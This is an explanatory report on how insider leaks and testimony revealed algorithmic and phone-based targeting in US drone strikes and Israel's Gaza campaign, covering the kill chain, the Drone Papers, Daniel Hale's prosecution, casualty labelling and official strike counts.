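# Insider testimony about algorithmic targeting in US drone strikes and the Gaza war

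## How strike targets are chosen and what outsiders can see

Algorithmic targeting is the use of software to help find, rank or track the people and buildings that an armed force may attack. Most public knowledge of it comes from two campaigns. Since 2002 the United States has used armed drones to kill suspected militants in Yemen, Pakistan, Somalia and other countries, often finding them through their phones. In the Gaza war, which began after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli army used newer systems to produce targets far faster than its analysts once could. Both governments keep the workings of their systems secret. The information that has become public came largely from insiders (analysts, drone operators and intelligence officers) who leaked documents or talked to journalists, mostly without giving their names.

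Military staffs use the term "kill chain" for the whole sequence from finding a target to checking the damage. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* breaks it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. These steps apply to targets that turn up at short notice. *JP 3-60* (2018), the U.S. joint targeting manual, describes the slower cycle for planned strikes, including its target lists and boards. An insider usually worked at one or two points in the sequence and could see those well but saw very little of the others.

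### One strike, step by step

Suppose a taxi driver in a provincial town sometimes carries members of an armed group, and an air force eventually kills him at home. The steps below follow American doctrine because it is public. Israel's rules are mostly secret, and the CIA, which ran many of the strikes in Pakistan, has published nothing comparable. Doctrine also describes how staff should work, and they may work differently when they are hurried.

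Agencies start gathering phone records, drone video, satellite images and informants' reports long before anyone has heard of the driver. Much of the phone data is metadata, which shows who called whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Software sorts the metadata and links the driver's phone to an address and to other phones. This stage leaves database entries that almost nobody outside the agencies can search.

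Then somebody nominates him as a target. An analyst may do this from scratch or on a program's suggestion. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes how such a program can compare a person's daily habits with those of people already under suspicion and flag him if they correlate. A taxi driver who visits the same houses as a courier, at the same hours, could easily score high. Under *JP 3-60*, the nomination opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages filed under an identity number. Staff store the intelligence, planning and legal material there, so the folder is the record most likely to explain afterwards why he died, if any single record could.

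Checking his identity involves two easily confused questions: whether the man in the house is the driver, and whether the driver belongs to the armed group. For positive identification, the U.S. Air Force lists visual recognition, electronic signals and friend-or-foe systems. These suit aircraft and vehicles better than a man in ordinary clothes, and they address only the first question. On the second, a commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet the target. *JP 3-60* makes this optional, on the ground that vetting everyone would overwhelm the agencies, and the commander does not have to follow their answer. A board then validates the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The agencies' replies, the board's decision and a new entry on a target list remain on file.

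Next, trained staff estimate how many bystanders the strike would kill or injure. Software does much of the calculation, and American forces must use a standard program for it when planning strikes with explosive weapons. The estimate goes into the file before the strike, which affects what insiders can later report. (The Israeli army's shorthand for collateral damage, *naza*, became the title of a 2026 documentary.) According to *JP 3-60*, the decision to strike must not rest on casualty figures alone, and cases above a set threshold go to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

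Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, military lawyers advise on strikes, but commanders and operators make the decision. The joint commander approves a ranked list of targets for planned strikes, while authority over fleeting targets can pass down to whichever command post has the best view of events. Software can rank the candidates and match them to aircraft. The written record consists of the approved list and the order.

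A crew then confirms the target and releases the weapon, leaving video and communication logs. But a drone that carries both cameras and missiles may go through the whole sequence on a single flight, finding, fixing, tracking and hitting somebody with far less coordination than a planned strike would get.

The last stage is assessment. Analysts study the video and later images to see whether the weapon hit and what it destroyed. *JP 3-60* lists four products of this stage: a battle damage assessment, an assessment of the munition, an assessment of collateral damage and a recommendation on whether to attack again. None of them covers whether the driver belonged on the list. A separate inquiry into civilian deaths may examine that question, if someone orders one. Otherwise, a mistake made at nomination can go unnoticed through every stage, and the strike can be counted as a success.

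### Recommending, locating, releasing

Software could have recommended the driver as a target, located him after people had chosen him, or, without further human action, released the weapon that killed him. The American and Gaza disclosures concern recommending and locating targets, while public argument about "killer robots" concerns the release of weapons.

A program that recommends is a decision-support system. It filters information, makes forecasts or proposes actions, and leaves the formal decision to a person. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024) distinguishes such systems from autonomous weapons, which can engage a target on their own. Locating people is a narrower task. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Israeli system known as "Where's Daddy?", which reportedly uses phone location data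 to alert operators when a person already on the target list reaches a given place. Even if a locating system works perfectly, it can help kill the wrong person if the list is wrong.

The boundary between deciding and advising is less firm than the definitions suggest. The American Patriot missile system can fall on either side of it depending on a setting. In manual mode an operator has to engage the target, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages without waiting for one. Within decision support, *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) treats processing intelligence and nominating targets as separate uses with separate problems. Much of the dispute over Gaza is about which of these took place. An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, defends the Israeli procedure on the grounds that AI is used only in the intelligence-gathering phase, which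 is followed by corroboration and legal review. If that is accurate, a bad output was one piece of evidence among several, but if officers treated the output as a nomination and went straight to planning the strike, it was nearly all the evidence they had.

This is also why the phrase "human in the loop" says little about how carefully a strike was reviewed. It means that a person has to act before the strike can go ahead, which an officer can do by spending a morning on the driver's file or by glancing at a screen and clicking. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement, can turn the human into a "passive approver". Lawyers came to the problem late. Dorsey and Bo (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that autonomous weapons have had most of the attention and decision-support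 systems comparatively little.

The human is there to catch false positives, people the system wrongly marks as militants. An autonomous weapon will attack a person it has wrongly marked unless something intervenes, while a decision-support system's error leads to an attack only if someone believes the output and acts on it.

A system that seems accurate can still produce many false positives. In a hypothetical region with a million phone users, 1,000 are militants. A program that correctly marks 90 per cent of the militants and wrongly marks 1 per cent of everyone else would mark 900 militants and 9,990 other people. Its precision, the share of marked people who are militants, would be about 8 per cent (900 out of 10,890). An official could truthfully say that the program finds nine in ten militants, even though about eleven in twelve of the people it marks are not militants. To interpret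 any accuracy figure in a leak or an interview, readers therefore need to know which group the percentage refers to.

### Named people and patterns of behaviour

The imagined strike targeted a particular man. American forces and the CIA also carried out signature strikes, in which they chose people by what they appeared to be doing, without knowing who they were. The targets might be armed men loading a truck, or men coming and going at a compound that analysts associated with a militant group.

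On 23 April 2015 the White House announced that an American strike on an al-Qaeda compound that January had killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The US had targeted the compound and learned afterwards who was in it. Ahmed Farouq, an American member of al-Qaeda, died in the same operation. Officials said they had not specifically targeted him and had no information that he was there.

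The two kinds of strike fail in different ways. When the attackers have a name, an outsider can at least ask whether they killed the person they wanted and whether he was what they took him for. In a signature strike there is no name to check, only a secret rule about suspicious behaviour. Scoring people by their phone records blurs the distinction. The taxi driver has a name and a folder, but he was put there because his habits resembled other men's. He is a named target on paper, but the reasoning behind the choice is much more like that of a signature strike.

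### What a crater leaves open

A reporter who reaches the driver's house the next morning can photograph the crater, identify bomb fragments and take down the names of the driver, his wife and their four children, all of whom were killed. She cannot tell from this what the army knew or intended. It may have mistaken the driver for a courier, or been right about him and accepted that his family would die. It may have been targeting a lodger who had left an hour earlier, the building itself or the house next door. These possibilities differ enormously in law and in blame, but they leave the same physical evidence. The evidence that would distinguish them is in the folder, the casualty estimate and the order.

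Insiders matter because they saw that material or wrote it. Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor, who directed the documentary about Gaza, are careful not to claim too much for such testimony in *‘NAZA’* (2026). They write that the devastation and the accounts of Gaza's residents were enough to show what Israel had done. The soldiers' testimony adds a view from before the strike, including the calculation of how many innocent people were likely to die in each house. The directors also conclude that the killing of civilians was intentional policy. No single officer's account of a strike could establish that conclusion, which depends on how many such accounts there are and how well they fit with other evidence.

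### Five kinds of evidence

A leaked document, if genuine, shows what an institution wrote at a certain date, and it was not meant for the public. But a slide may describe a plan that nobody carried out, or a study by people who wanted a bigger budget, and the leaker chose which pages to take. Documents make up a large part of the American record, while the Gaza record consists mainly of interviews. One exception is a set of internal Israeli army documents, obtained by the newspaper *Haaretz* in 2026, about onboard drone software that detects and classifies targets.

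Witnesses can explain what documents leave out, such as how long a check really took or which rule everyone ignored. When witnesses give their own names, others can confirm their service records, question them and look for a grudge. These witnesses also risk prison, which is some reason to take their accounts seriously but does not make them accurate. A drone operator who watched a house for weeks may not know why it was on the target list.

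When a witness is anonymous, readers have to rely on the journalist, who knows the witness's name and should have verified the witness's job. Several anonymous witnesses are better than one, but they may not be independent. Six officers from one unit may all be repeating what a single commander told them, and readers who do not know their posts cannot rule this out. Corroboration requires a source that does not depend on the witness.

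Official statements are most credible when they damage the government that makes them, as with the two hostages. A denial carries less weight when the government holds the records and does not release them, but it is still worth reading closely because it often contains an admission. For example, a spokesman who disputes what a system is for has usually confirmed that it exists.

Casualty records are lists of the dead with names, ages, dates and places, compiled by health ministries, monitoring groups or reporters. Of all the sources, they depend least on anyone's account of motives. With enough records, outsiders can check what a witness says. If officers report that the army preferred to bomb men at home, for example, whole families should appear in the lists under the same date and address. But the records cannot show why an army struck a house, and they are often weakest on which of the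 dead were fighters, the question governments argue about most.

### Main disclosures, 2014–2026

- **February 2014:** The Intercept, an American news site, reports that the National Security Agency locates people for drone strikes by tracking their phones. Its sources include a former drone operator.
- **May 2015:** The Intercept publishes agency slides on SKYNET, a programme that scored phone users in Pakistan as possible couriers.
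- **October 2015:** The same site publishes the Drone Papers, a set of secret documents on American strikes.
- **July 2016:** The US government releases its first overall count of deaths from strikes outside active war zones.
- **March 2021:** Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, pleads guilty to giving a reporter classified documents about drone warfare.
- **November 2023:** +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call report on The Gospel, an Israeli system that recommends buildings as targets.
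- **April 2024:** The two outlets report on Lavender, which marks individuals, and on "Where's Daddy?".
- **June 2024:** The Israeli army publishes its own account of how it uses data technologies in intelligence work.
- **March 2025:** *The Guardian* reports that the army is building a tool like ChatGPT from intercepted Palestinian communications.
- **September 2026:** *NAZA*, which draws on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, opens at the Venice film festival.
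- **December 2026:** *The Guardian* announces that it will show the film free on its website from 7 December, according to C21Media's *The Guardian to release Gaza doc for free on website* (2026).

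## The leaked US drone documents of 2015

On 15 October 2015 The Intercept published the Drone Papers, a series of articles about American strikes in Yemen, Somalia and Afghanistan, along with the secret slides they were based on. It said the slides came from an unnamed source in the intelligence community. In March 2021 Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, pleaded guilty to giving classified documents to a reporter. The dates in the court papers leave little doubt that the slides were among those documents. The Intercept has declined to say whether Hale was its source.

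### From Bagram to The Intercept

Hale enlisted in July 2009 and trained in languages and intelligence. From March to August 2012 he served with a special operations task force at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The indictment in *United States of America v. Daniel Everette Hale* (2019), filed in a federal court in Virginia, describes his job there as "identifying, tracking, and targeting threat networks and targets". In a letter to his judge, published in full in *Sentenced to 45 Months in Federal Prison, Former Air Force Intelligence Analyst* (2021), Hale said he located the phones of suspected militants. An imagery analyst in the United States, working with a drone pilot and a camera operator, then used the position to watch whoever had the phone. Usually they recorded a suspect's daily life. Sometimes troops tried to capture him, and sometimes commanders considered killing him where he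 stood. Hale worked near the start of the kill chain, but he often watched the strikes on a screen.

Hale met the reporter in April 2013, at a book event in Washington, while he was still in the Air Force and assigned to the National Security Agency. Prosecutors did not name the reporter, but the Online Journalism Awards' *The Drone Papers* identifies the journalist whom the source approached as Jeremy Scahill, who had written books on military contractors and special operations. Over the following autumn and winter, after Hale had left the Air Force, the two had at least three encrypted conversations. In December 2013 Hale joined Leidos, a defence contractor, which placed him as a political geography analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the government's mapping and imagery service.

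On 28 February 2014 Hale printed six documents at work, five marked SECRET and one TOP SECRET. About four hours later he texted the reporter to ask whether he could come on Monday. The reporter, who was in Los Angeles for the Oscars, offered to try to change his flight. The reporter's news outlet published all six documents in October 2015. According to emptywheel's blog post *On the Curious Timing of Daniel Everette Hale's Arrest* (2019), FBI agents seem to have searched Hale's home on 8 August 2014 and found a thumb drive holding part of one of the six. The government did not arrest him until May 2019.

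Hale printed 36 documents at the mapping agency, four of them duplicates. Of the other 32, nine related to his job and 23 did not. Prosecutors said that at least 17 of those 23 reached the reporter or his outlet, which published them at intervals between July 2014 and December 2016. The leak was therefore larger than the Drone Papers. All six of the October 2015 documents were unrelated to the work Hale was doing when he printed them.

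One set of slides concerns Operation Haymaker, a campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan that was under way during Hale's earlier posting at Bagram. The Intercept described its source as someone who had worked on targeting missions in Afghanistan, so the source could explain the Haymaker slides from experience. The indictment does not describe Hale taking part in the Yemen and Somalia operations, and he knew the slides about them as a reader with a security clearance, although his letter mentions watching one strike in Yemen from Bagram.

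The best evidence that the documents are genuine comes from the prosecution. In 2015 a Defense Department spokesperson said only that the department did not comment on the details of classified reports. By 2019 the officials responsible for classifying the eleven secret documents that the outlet had published were prepared to state that the documents were correctly marked when Hale printed them and that the markings still applied, which they would be unlikely to do for forgeries.

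### One Pentagon study, in two versions

The Yemen and Somalia slides come from a single study by members of the Pentagon's Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Task Force. The Intercept obtained it as a long presentation from February 2013 and an executive summary from May 2013. The study covers operations between January 2011 and the summer of 2012 by the Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the military's most secret counterterrorism units. The figures appear to exclude CIA operations.

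The Intercept's *The Kill Chain* reconstructs the approval procedure from a slide in the May version. Analysts condensed their information on a suspect into a short profile, known as a "baseball card", and put it in a folder with operational details. The folder went to the regional command (Central Command for Yemen, Africa Command for Somalia), then to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Secretary of Defense, and then to the president's senior security advisers and their deputies. The president approved the target after an average of 58 days. The military then had 60 days to act.

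He did not approve individual strikes. For each one, the task force needed the agreement of the regional command, the American ambassador, the CIA station chief and, at least on paper, the government of the country concerned, and any one of them could stop it. A former special operations officer told The Intercept that analysts had to rebuild the whole case if the 60-day limit ran out, which gave people a reason to shoot while they still had permission. In Somalia, the average time between approval and death was 8.3 months, according to the documents, so the military must often have missed the deadline or renewed it.

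The rules on the slides are looser than those the White House published the same month. The published rules required that a target pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, and that it be nearly certain that a strike would not kill or injure any civilian. On the slides, the target had to be a threat to U.S. "interest or personnel". His presence had to be nearly certain and supported by two forms of intelligence, but the estimate of harm to bystanders only had to be low. The study may describe rules that the White House was about to replace, since its data stop in 2012. A spokesperson for the National Security Council would not explain the difference.

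At the end of June 2012 the president had authorised 16 targets in Yemen and four in Somalia. Over 2011 and 2012 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British group that compiles reports of strikes, counted at least 54 American attacks in Yemen and at least 293 dead, 55 of them civilians. The CIA was also flying over Yemen with its own list, and officials said in 2012 that Obama had approved a form of signature strike there, so the gap between 16 targets and 293 dead does not mean that the military killed hundreds of bystanders in pursuit of 16 men. But bystanders do account for part of it. The slides' history of the hunt for one man, whom planners called Objective Rhodes, includes an April 2012 strike that missed him and killed two other people, who are listed as enemies.

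The study's main complaint was about intelligence. The Intercept's *Firing Blind* reports that intercepted communications made up more than half of the material analysts used to build targets in Yemen and Somalia. Much of it came from foreign governments, and the study rated the military's own ability to collect it as "poor" and "limited". American forces had 8,900 reports of cellphone data a month in Afghanistan, compared with 160 for Somalia and 50 for Yemen. Aircraft based in Djibouti could spend half their time in transit, and when several of them gathered over one man before a strike, nobody was watching the other targets. Strikes, which made up three quarters of the operations, worsened the shortage because there was usually no one on the ground afterward to search the house or question a prisoner. Analysts then had to find the next target from the same few intercepts.

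These complaints deserve slightly less weight because the military wanted more drones, more bases and better listening equipment, and a study reporting shortages helped its case. The study's monthly counts are harder to slant than its descriptions, though. Michael Flynn, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency from 2012 to 2014, also told The Intercept on the record that there had been "way too much reliance" on technical intelligence. He said someone has to confirm that the person is really there, "because what you really intercepted was the phone".

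The source told The Intercept that analysts sometimes linked a phone to the wrong person, and could follow a "really hot target" for months or years before finding out that "it was his mother's phone the whole time". He called such cases countless but gave no date, place or number. His remark is decent evidence that the error happened, but it doesn't show how often.

### The Haymaker numbers

Operation Haymaker was a campaign of raids and airstrikes against al-Qaeda and the Taliban in the mountain provinces of Kunar and Nuristan. The most quoted figure in the Drone Papers is that nearly nine in ten people killed in Haymaker's airstrikes were not the intended targets. That figure covers only five months, around the summer of 2012. The numbers below are from The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*. A "jackpot" is the person a mission set out to capture or kill.

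| Five months of 2012 | Raids | Airstrikes |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| People captured | 61 | none listed |
| People killed | 2 | 155 |
| Jackpots | 13 | 19 |
| Jackpots per mission | 48% | 70% |

The last row appears to be the military's measure of success, and the deaths of other people do not affect it. The table does not show whether the 19 jackpots are among the 155 dead, but this barely changes the share of the dead who were not the target, which is 88 per cent (136 of 155) if the jackpots are included and 89 per cent (155 of 174) if they are not.

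A separate chart covers the fourteen months from January 2012 to February 2013. Airstrikes killed 219 people, with 35 jackpots, so 84 per cent of the dead were not targets. (The article gives "at least" 35 in one place and "no more than" 35 in another.) If both sets of figures count people in the same way, removing the five months behind the famous figure leaves 64 dead and 16 jackpots. Three in four of those killed in the remaining months were therefore not targets, a lower share than in the five months.

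The ratio is also a poor measure of mistaken identity, because it depends mostly on how many people were near the target when the missile arrived. According to the source, every mission began as an attempt to find one person. Even if all 27 airstrikes had killed their targets, 128 of the 155 people killed, or 83 per cent, would not have been the target. At least eight of the 27 strikes had no jackpot, which is a better clue to how often the crews failed to kill the person they were after, though the table doesn't show why those strikes failed.

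### "Enemy killed in action"

Someone killed in a strike who was not its target could still have been a combatant. American troops in Afghanistan could lawfully attack a Taliban fighter even if his name was on no list. Hale's letter shows how hard it could be to tell who was a fighter. Within days of reaching Bagram, he watched a strike on some men who were brewing tea around a campfire before dawn in Paktika province. One was a suspected Taliban member, identified by the phone in his pocket. The others were armed, of military age and sitting with him. They could have been his unit, or neighbours who carried guns because everybody did, as people had in the rural mountain community where Hale grew up. A table like Haymaker's would record the suspected Taliban member as a jackpot and the others as enemies killed in action.

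The military abbreviated that label to EKIA. The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary* defines it as someone killed when operators miss their target, which is too narrow. In November 2012 a drone crew fired at a man they took for Qari Munib, an alleged Taliban subcommander, and the report recorded one EKIA while confirmation of the jackpot was still pending. EKIA therefore seems to have been a general term for the dead, whether or not they were the intended targets, and the 155 probably included the 19 jackpots.

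The source described the most important rule: unless evidence emerged that a dead person was not a military-age man or not an unlawful combatant, "They label them EKIA". This rule is not on the slides. It rests on the source's word in 2015 and on Hale's in 2021, when he wrote that such people were "nearly always designated enemies killed in action unless proven otherwise". The two are very probably the same man, so their statements count as one person's testimony. The table is consistent with his account, since it lists 155 enemies and has no entry for civilians or unidentified people.

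If the rule worked as he said, the military counted people it killed as enemies when it did not know who they were, so the less it knew about them, the better its figures looked. A drone camera cannot establish a stranger's identity, and in remote valleys often nobody went to ask.

Munib's case suggests that even when a strike had a named target, it could be unclear who had died. The written request for the strike rated confidence in the target at between nine and ten out of ten. The drone fired, and the task force watched people collect the remains. Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib the previous day, in an operation it did not describe as a drone strike. Either the announcement disguised what had happened, or the drone had killed somebody else and the military had already recorded that person as an enemy.

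Other records make it likely that some of the unnamed dead were civilians, but they don't show what share. The Intercept cites a United Nations finding that civilian casualties from drone strikes in Afghanistan tripled between 2012 and 2013, with Kunar accounting for almost a third of civilian deaths from air operations. American forces also made condolence payments for 27 deaths in Kunar over three fiscal years, though the records do not link the payments to Haymaker or even to airstrikes. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties under contract to the military and spoke under his own name, found that drone strikes in Afghanistan were ten times as likely to kill civilians as strikes by conventional aircraft.

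### Little about algorithms

The Drone Papers contain very little about algorithms. The SKYNET slides, published five months earlier, describe a program that scores suspects or proposes a name, but nothing that The Intercept reported from the Drone Papers does. One top-secret document shows how a watchlist appeared on the screens of drone personnel, with codes from SIM cards and handsets tied to particular people so that operators could locate them. A slide on "Manhunting Basics" includes social network analysis, the mapping of who knows whom, which analysts can do with or without software.

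The Drone Papers describe people choosing the targets, so they are not proof of killing by algorithm. The source said the process relied on intercepts and several layers of fallible human interpretation. He thought the machines' main effect on his colleagues was to give them a sense of "godlike powers". Some of the errors did not depend on technology. Early in the war in Afghanistan, a business rival falsely told the Americans that Haji Matin, a timber trader in Kunar, was a militant. They bombed his house and killed several of his relatives, and he then did become an insurgent leader.

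The leaked documents bear on the data an algorithm would have had to learn from. If the strike records listed the unknown men killed as enemies, a program trained on those records would find hardly any mistakes in them.

### The official counts

The White House, the Pentagon and Special Operations Command declined to comment on the series in 2015. The US government released its first official totals of strikes and deaths in July 2016. The Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) covers the period from President Obama's inauguration in January 2009 to the end of 2015. It reports that 473 strikes killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 non-combatants.

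These totals cannot confirm or refute the Haymaker slides because they exclude Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Non-combatants make up at most 5 per cent of the deaths in these totals. The Director said that estimates from non-governmental organisations for the same period ranged from more than 200 to slightly more than 900 possible non-combatant deaths. He attributed the difference to secret intelligence about who belonged to armed groups, video from before and after strikes, and false reports that militants planted in the local press. These explanations are plausible, but outsiders cannot test them because he published no list of strikes.

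The Director contradicted the leak on how the dead were labelled. In a footnote, the Director denied that "all military-aged males in the vicinity of a target" were counted as combatants. That denial alone could be consistent with the source's account, because the source had said such men were counted as enemies only when nobody had evidence to the contrary. But the Director also said that the non-combatant range includes deaths where there was "an insufficient basis" for judging the person a combatant, which is the reverse of the rule the source described. Both accounts could be accurate, since they concern different places and partly different agencies, and the Director added that the review process had changed over time.

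The totals depend a good deal on how analysts resolved doubtful cases. Those totals average at least five dead combatants per strike, so unless crews routinely targeted several known men at once, analysts had to decide the status of many people who died beside a target.

Obama also ordered that the count continue. Section 3 of the White House's *United States Policy on Pre- and Post-Strike Measures To Address Civilian Casualties* (2016) required the Director of National Intelligence to publish each year's figures by the following 1 May. The Director's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) reported 53 strikes. The Trump administration ignored the deadline in 2018, as Fortune (2019) reported, and in March 2019 Trump abolished the reporting requirement with the White House's *Revocation of Reporting Requirement*. He left the rest of Obama's order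 in place, including its provisions on precautions, investigations and payments to families.

In a letter to Congress, Trump justified the change by saying that the law already required a separate Pentagon report on civilian casualties. Human Rights First objected at the time that the rule he revoked had covered strikes by every government body, "not just the military". The change matters most for CIA strikes, which the Pentagon's report does not have to include.

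The Pentagon must still report civilian casualties. It attributed 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries in 2025 to American operations, compared with two deaths and two injuries in 2024, according to Singh and Ali (2026) of Reuters. All of the 2025 casualties came from three strikes in Yemen that April. In February 2026 Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents there, so the totals may rise.

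### The case against Hale

A grand jury indicted Hale in March 2019 on five counts. Four concerned obtaining, keeping and disclosing secret information, and the fifth was theft of government property. On 31 March 2021 he pleaded guilty to one count of retaining and transmitting national defence information. The maximum penalty was ten years, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia's *Former Intelligence Analyst Pleads Guilty to Disclosing Classified Information*. On 27 July Judge Liam O'Grady sentenced him to 45 months in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Intelligence Analyst Sentenced to 45 Months in Prison*. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Daniel Hale sentenced to 45 months in leak prosecution* reports that only Chelsea Manning, Reality Winner and Terry Albury had received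 longer sentences for leaks under the Espionage Act.

The Espionage Act of 1917 does not allow defendants to argue that they meant to inform the public, but both sides argued about motive at sentencing. The Intercept (2021), which is not a neutral party, reported the filings at length. Prosecutors called Hale vain and "enamored of journalists", and said that Islamic State had reproduced two of the documents in a guidebook for its followers. Harry Cooper, a former senior CIA official who reviewed the documents and gave a declaration in the case, thought that publication had posed no substantial risk to national security. He argued that an enemy who gains an advantage from a secret does not advertise having it, and that the guidebook showed Islamic State was treating the papers as trophies. The government's evidence of possible harm is under seal, and even the probation officer who advised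 the judge had not seen some of the key facts.

Hale gave his own reasons in the letter, eleven handwritten pages dated 18 July 2021. He wrote at length about one afternoon near Jalalabad, when his unit was following a group of car-bomb makers. A drone fired at a suspect's car in wind and cloud and missed by a few metres. Hale saw the driver get out, followed by a woman who began pulling something from the back. A couple of days later, his commanding officer told the unit that the couple's daughters, aged five and three, had been in the car. The officer said Afghan soldiers had found them in a dumpster, the elder dead of shrapnel wounds and the younger alive but badly dehydrated.

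In 2013 Hale heard Obama promise "near certainty" that strikes would not hit civilians, and compared this with what he knew of how the military labelled the dead. That November he went to a peace conference in Washington, where a Yemeni man described the August 2012 strike that had killed his brother Salem, an imam, and their cousin Waleed, a policeman. Hale had watched the strike from Bagram and clapped. He wrote in his letter that the militants found Salem in the shade, but The Intercept reported that the strike happened at night. Soon after the conference he took the contractor's job for the money. One day after work, two colleagues he admired put on old footage of drone strikes for entertainment. He wrote that he decided to contact the reporter "to stop the cycle of violence".

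Hale wrote the letter as a plea to a judge, and the dates in the indictment complicate its account. He had met the reporter by April 2013, before the speech, the conference and the footage. In May he told a friend that the reporter wanted him to talk about drones at a film screening, and in July he sent the reporter a CV that expressed particular interest in more counterterrorism work. These could be the actions of a troubled man who had not made up his mind, or of the man the prosecutors described. His motives don't affect whether the slides are genuine, but they may have affected which pages he chose to print.

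O'Grady viewed Hale's motive more favorably than the prosecutors had. He called Hale's stance on drones "courageous and principled" but found that his actions had gone beyond it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Former analyst who leaked sensitive drone details sentenced to nearly four years*. The Los Angeles Times (2021) reported that O'Grady told Hale he had options other than giving secrets to a reporter, and said that the sentence had to deter others from doing the same.

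## Phone data and machine scoring in the US programme

Hale spent much of his time at Bagram finding phones. In February 2014, twenty months before the Drone Papers, The Intercept published an account of that kind of work by an anonymous former drone operator. He had served on a task force of the Joint Special Operations Command and had worked with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. "We're not going after people – we're going after their phones," he told the site. He said the task force often attacked a phone and hoped the right man was carrying it.

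### A handset and its holder

A mobile phone identifies itself to nearby masts with two numbers, one for its SIM card and one for the handset. American drones carried a device that imitated a mast, so that a target's phone connected to it without his noticing. Bruce Schneier explains in *Everything We Know About How the NSA Tracks People's Physical Location* that the device measures the strength of the phone's signal several times as the drone circles, and each measurement gives an approximate distance. Each distance places the phone somewhere on a ring, and the phone is close to where the rings from different points on the flight path cross.

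The Intercept reported that this method let the military locate a phone to within 30 feet. The special operations version was code-named GILGAMESH. The CIA used a similar system, SHENANIGANS, which also picked up computers and wireless routers. One of its operators wrote that a six-month mission in 2012 had mapped the wireless networks of nearly every major town in Yemen.

Thirty feet is close enough to pick out a house or a car. To conclude that a particular militant is inside, analysts must also be right that the number is his, that he still has the SIM card and that nobody has borrowed the phone. The former operator said that some targets had as many as 16 SIM cards. Some Taliban leaders, he said, had everyone at a meeting put their cards in a bag, mixed them up and handed them out again. Other targets did not know they were being tracked and lent their phones to friends, wives or children.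 In all these cases, the missile could kill the wrong person even if the equipment worked perfectly. A strike or a night raid confirmed that the phone was there, he said, "but we don't know who's behind it, who's holding it."

He said a strike required at least two sources of intelligence, but that both often relied on NSA data. In Yemen the usual pair was a phone signal and drone video. The video did provide a real check on the target's identity. The Intercept reported that, according to the Pentagon study in the Drone Papers, analysts who had located a target looked for distinguishing physical features in the footage. A British document on Afghanistan mentions clothing and gait. So the operator exaggerated somewhat when he said that the military went after phones and not people. But if analysts had tied a phone to the wrong name at the start, they would have learned the wrong man's walk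 from earlier footage, and the video would have seemed to confirm the phone data. Also, only some of the Reaper drones had high-definition cameras at the time of the study.

Other sources confirm that the military found people by their phones. NSA documents from Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked the agency's files in 2013, describe the tracking devices. In July 2013, the Washington Post wrote about the NSA's phone-location cell, drawing on former senior officials who were proud of it. Geographical Imaginations, the geographer Derek Gregory's blog, highlighted the newspaper's description of phones as "targeting beacons". The cell's motto was "We Track 'Em, You Whack 'Em". The human rights lawyer Sarah Knuckey, quoted by the blog Privacy SOS, said civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas had spoken of SIM tracking for years.

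It is much less clear how often phone tracking led to the wrong person being killed. The operator said innocent people had "absolutely" died because of it, and also that it had killed terrorists and broken up groups that planted roadside bombs. He estimated that it had triggered almost 90 per cent of the strikes and night raids he worked on in Afghanistan. He based this on mission reports, which recorded what had set off each operation, so it is a fairly good estimate of how much the task force relied on phones, but it doesn't show how often the target was wrong. He thought mistakes were more likely in Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan, where the Americans had fewer informants, but he was inferring this from his experience in Afghanistan.

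The Intercept's article gives no date or place for a strike on a borrowed phone, so nobody can check one. Investigators can examine a mistaken killing when they have a name to start from. In *The Takhar attack*, for example, Clark traced the intelligence failures that led American special forces to kill Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001.

The operator said the president's authorisations lasted 60 days. Outsiders could not check this in 2014, but the Pentagon slides of 2015 give the same figure. The Intercept did not name him, however, so he may also be the source of the Drone Papers, in which case the two accounts would not be independent.

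The White House did not deny the account. Caitlin Hayden, a spokesperson for the National Security Council, said that "our assessments are not based on a single piece of information". She would not say whether the government ever ordered strikes without human intelligence. Both responses are compatible with the operator's account, since a phone signal and a video together are more than a single piece of information.

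### Hayden's remark

Two months later Michael Hayden, a much more senior insider, came close to confirming the practice in a debate with the law professor David Cole at Johns Hopkins University. Hayden had run the NSA from 1999 to 2005 and the CIA from 2006 to 2009. According to Just Security's *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA*, Cole quoted a former NSA lawyer's view that anyone with enough metadata hardly needs the content of people's calls. Hayden called this "absolutely correct" and added, "We kill people based on metadata."

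People who quote him usually stop there, but ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014) includes his next sentence: "But that's not what we do with this metadata". By "this metadata" he apparently meant Americans' phone records. He was defending the NSA's collection of them by contrasting it with what the government did abroad, so his admission still stands for operations abroad.

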